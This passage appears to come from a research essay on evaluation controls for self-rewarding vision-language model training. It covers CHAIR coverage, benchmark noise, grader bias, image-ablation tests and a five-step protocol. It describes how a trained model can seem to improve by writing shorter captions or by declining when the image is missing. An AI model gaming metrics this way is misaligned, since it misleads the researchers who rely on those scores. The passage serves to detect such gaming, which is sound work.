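CHAIR does not penalise omissions, which matters for Calibrated Self-Rewarding because the two CHAIR scores accounted for more than half the rise in its averages. Suppose a photograph contains six of the objects that CHAIR tracks. A caption that names four of them and one absent object has a CHAIR-i of 20% and a coverage, the share of real objects it names, of 67%. A caption that names only two of the real objects has a better CHAIR-i of zero, but its coverage is 33%.

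The basic control is to report coverage and caption length alongside CHAIR. A stricter control is to shorten the untrained model's captions until they name as many objects as the trained model's. If the shortened captions score as well as the trained model's, the apparent gain came from writing less. Training another copy of the model on random labels is also worthwhile, because Li, Fan and colleagues lowered CHAIR-s about as much with random pairs as with pairs that a program had checked.

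Description benchmarks such as LLaVA-W are small, so their scores are noisy. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across LLaVA-W's 60 questions, the average difference has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a 3-point gain could easily be chance. In *Phantom Gains*, a test with 10 prompts suggested that self-training had lowered the refusal rate by 10 points, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts.

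Adding more test questions would not remove the grading model's bias towards a certain style. Li, Fan and colleagues trained one scorer to prefer human captions to a model's own captions of the same images. It agreed with people on 36% of pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, worse than guessing, and it favoured captions with more hallucinations in every reranking test. General-purpose graders may be harder to mislead, but a study can check for this bias by adding a second grader from another developer, comparing answers of similar length and having people grade a sample without knowing which model wrote which answer. Grading two separate sets of answers from the untrained model would show how much the score varies by chance.

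Finally, a model can answer some visual questions from the text alone. The control is to test both versions of the model with the image and without it:

$$\text{image-dependent gain} = (A'_{\text{image}} - A'_{\text{none}}) - (A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{none}})$$

If training raises accuracy from 60% to 66% with the image and from 40% to 45% without it, only one of the six points depends on the image. The prompt has to require an answer in both cases. Otherwise, a model that learns to decline when the image is missing will seem to have gained visual skill.

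### A protocol for testing a loop

A team can combine these controls in one experiment:

1. Keep a set of images and questions out of training. In each round, have people mark a sample of the current model's answers to them, and measure how often the model's own labels agree. At about 80% agreement, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of 4 points with 200 marked answers per round and 1.8 points with 1,000. Also have the model judge a fixed set of older marked answers every time. If agreement falls only on the new answers, they may have become harder to judge, but if it falls on both sets, the judge itself has probably got worse.
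2. Report coverage, length and the share of responses that reach the length limit beside every hallucination score.
3. Run the question benchmarks with and without the image. Add altered images such as the four-stripe shoe, on which the language prior gives the wrong answer.
4. Repeat the training at least three times with different random seeds, and evaluate the untrained model often enough to measure the null. Compare pass@k at small and large $k$ as well as average accuracy.
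5. Fix the number of rounds in advance, continue well past the first gain and report every round, not only the best. When RISE ran without its checks, the collapse came only in the last third of training. The vote-rewarded runs in *Phantom Gains* collapsed after one, two and three updates, even though all three used the same problems in the same order.
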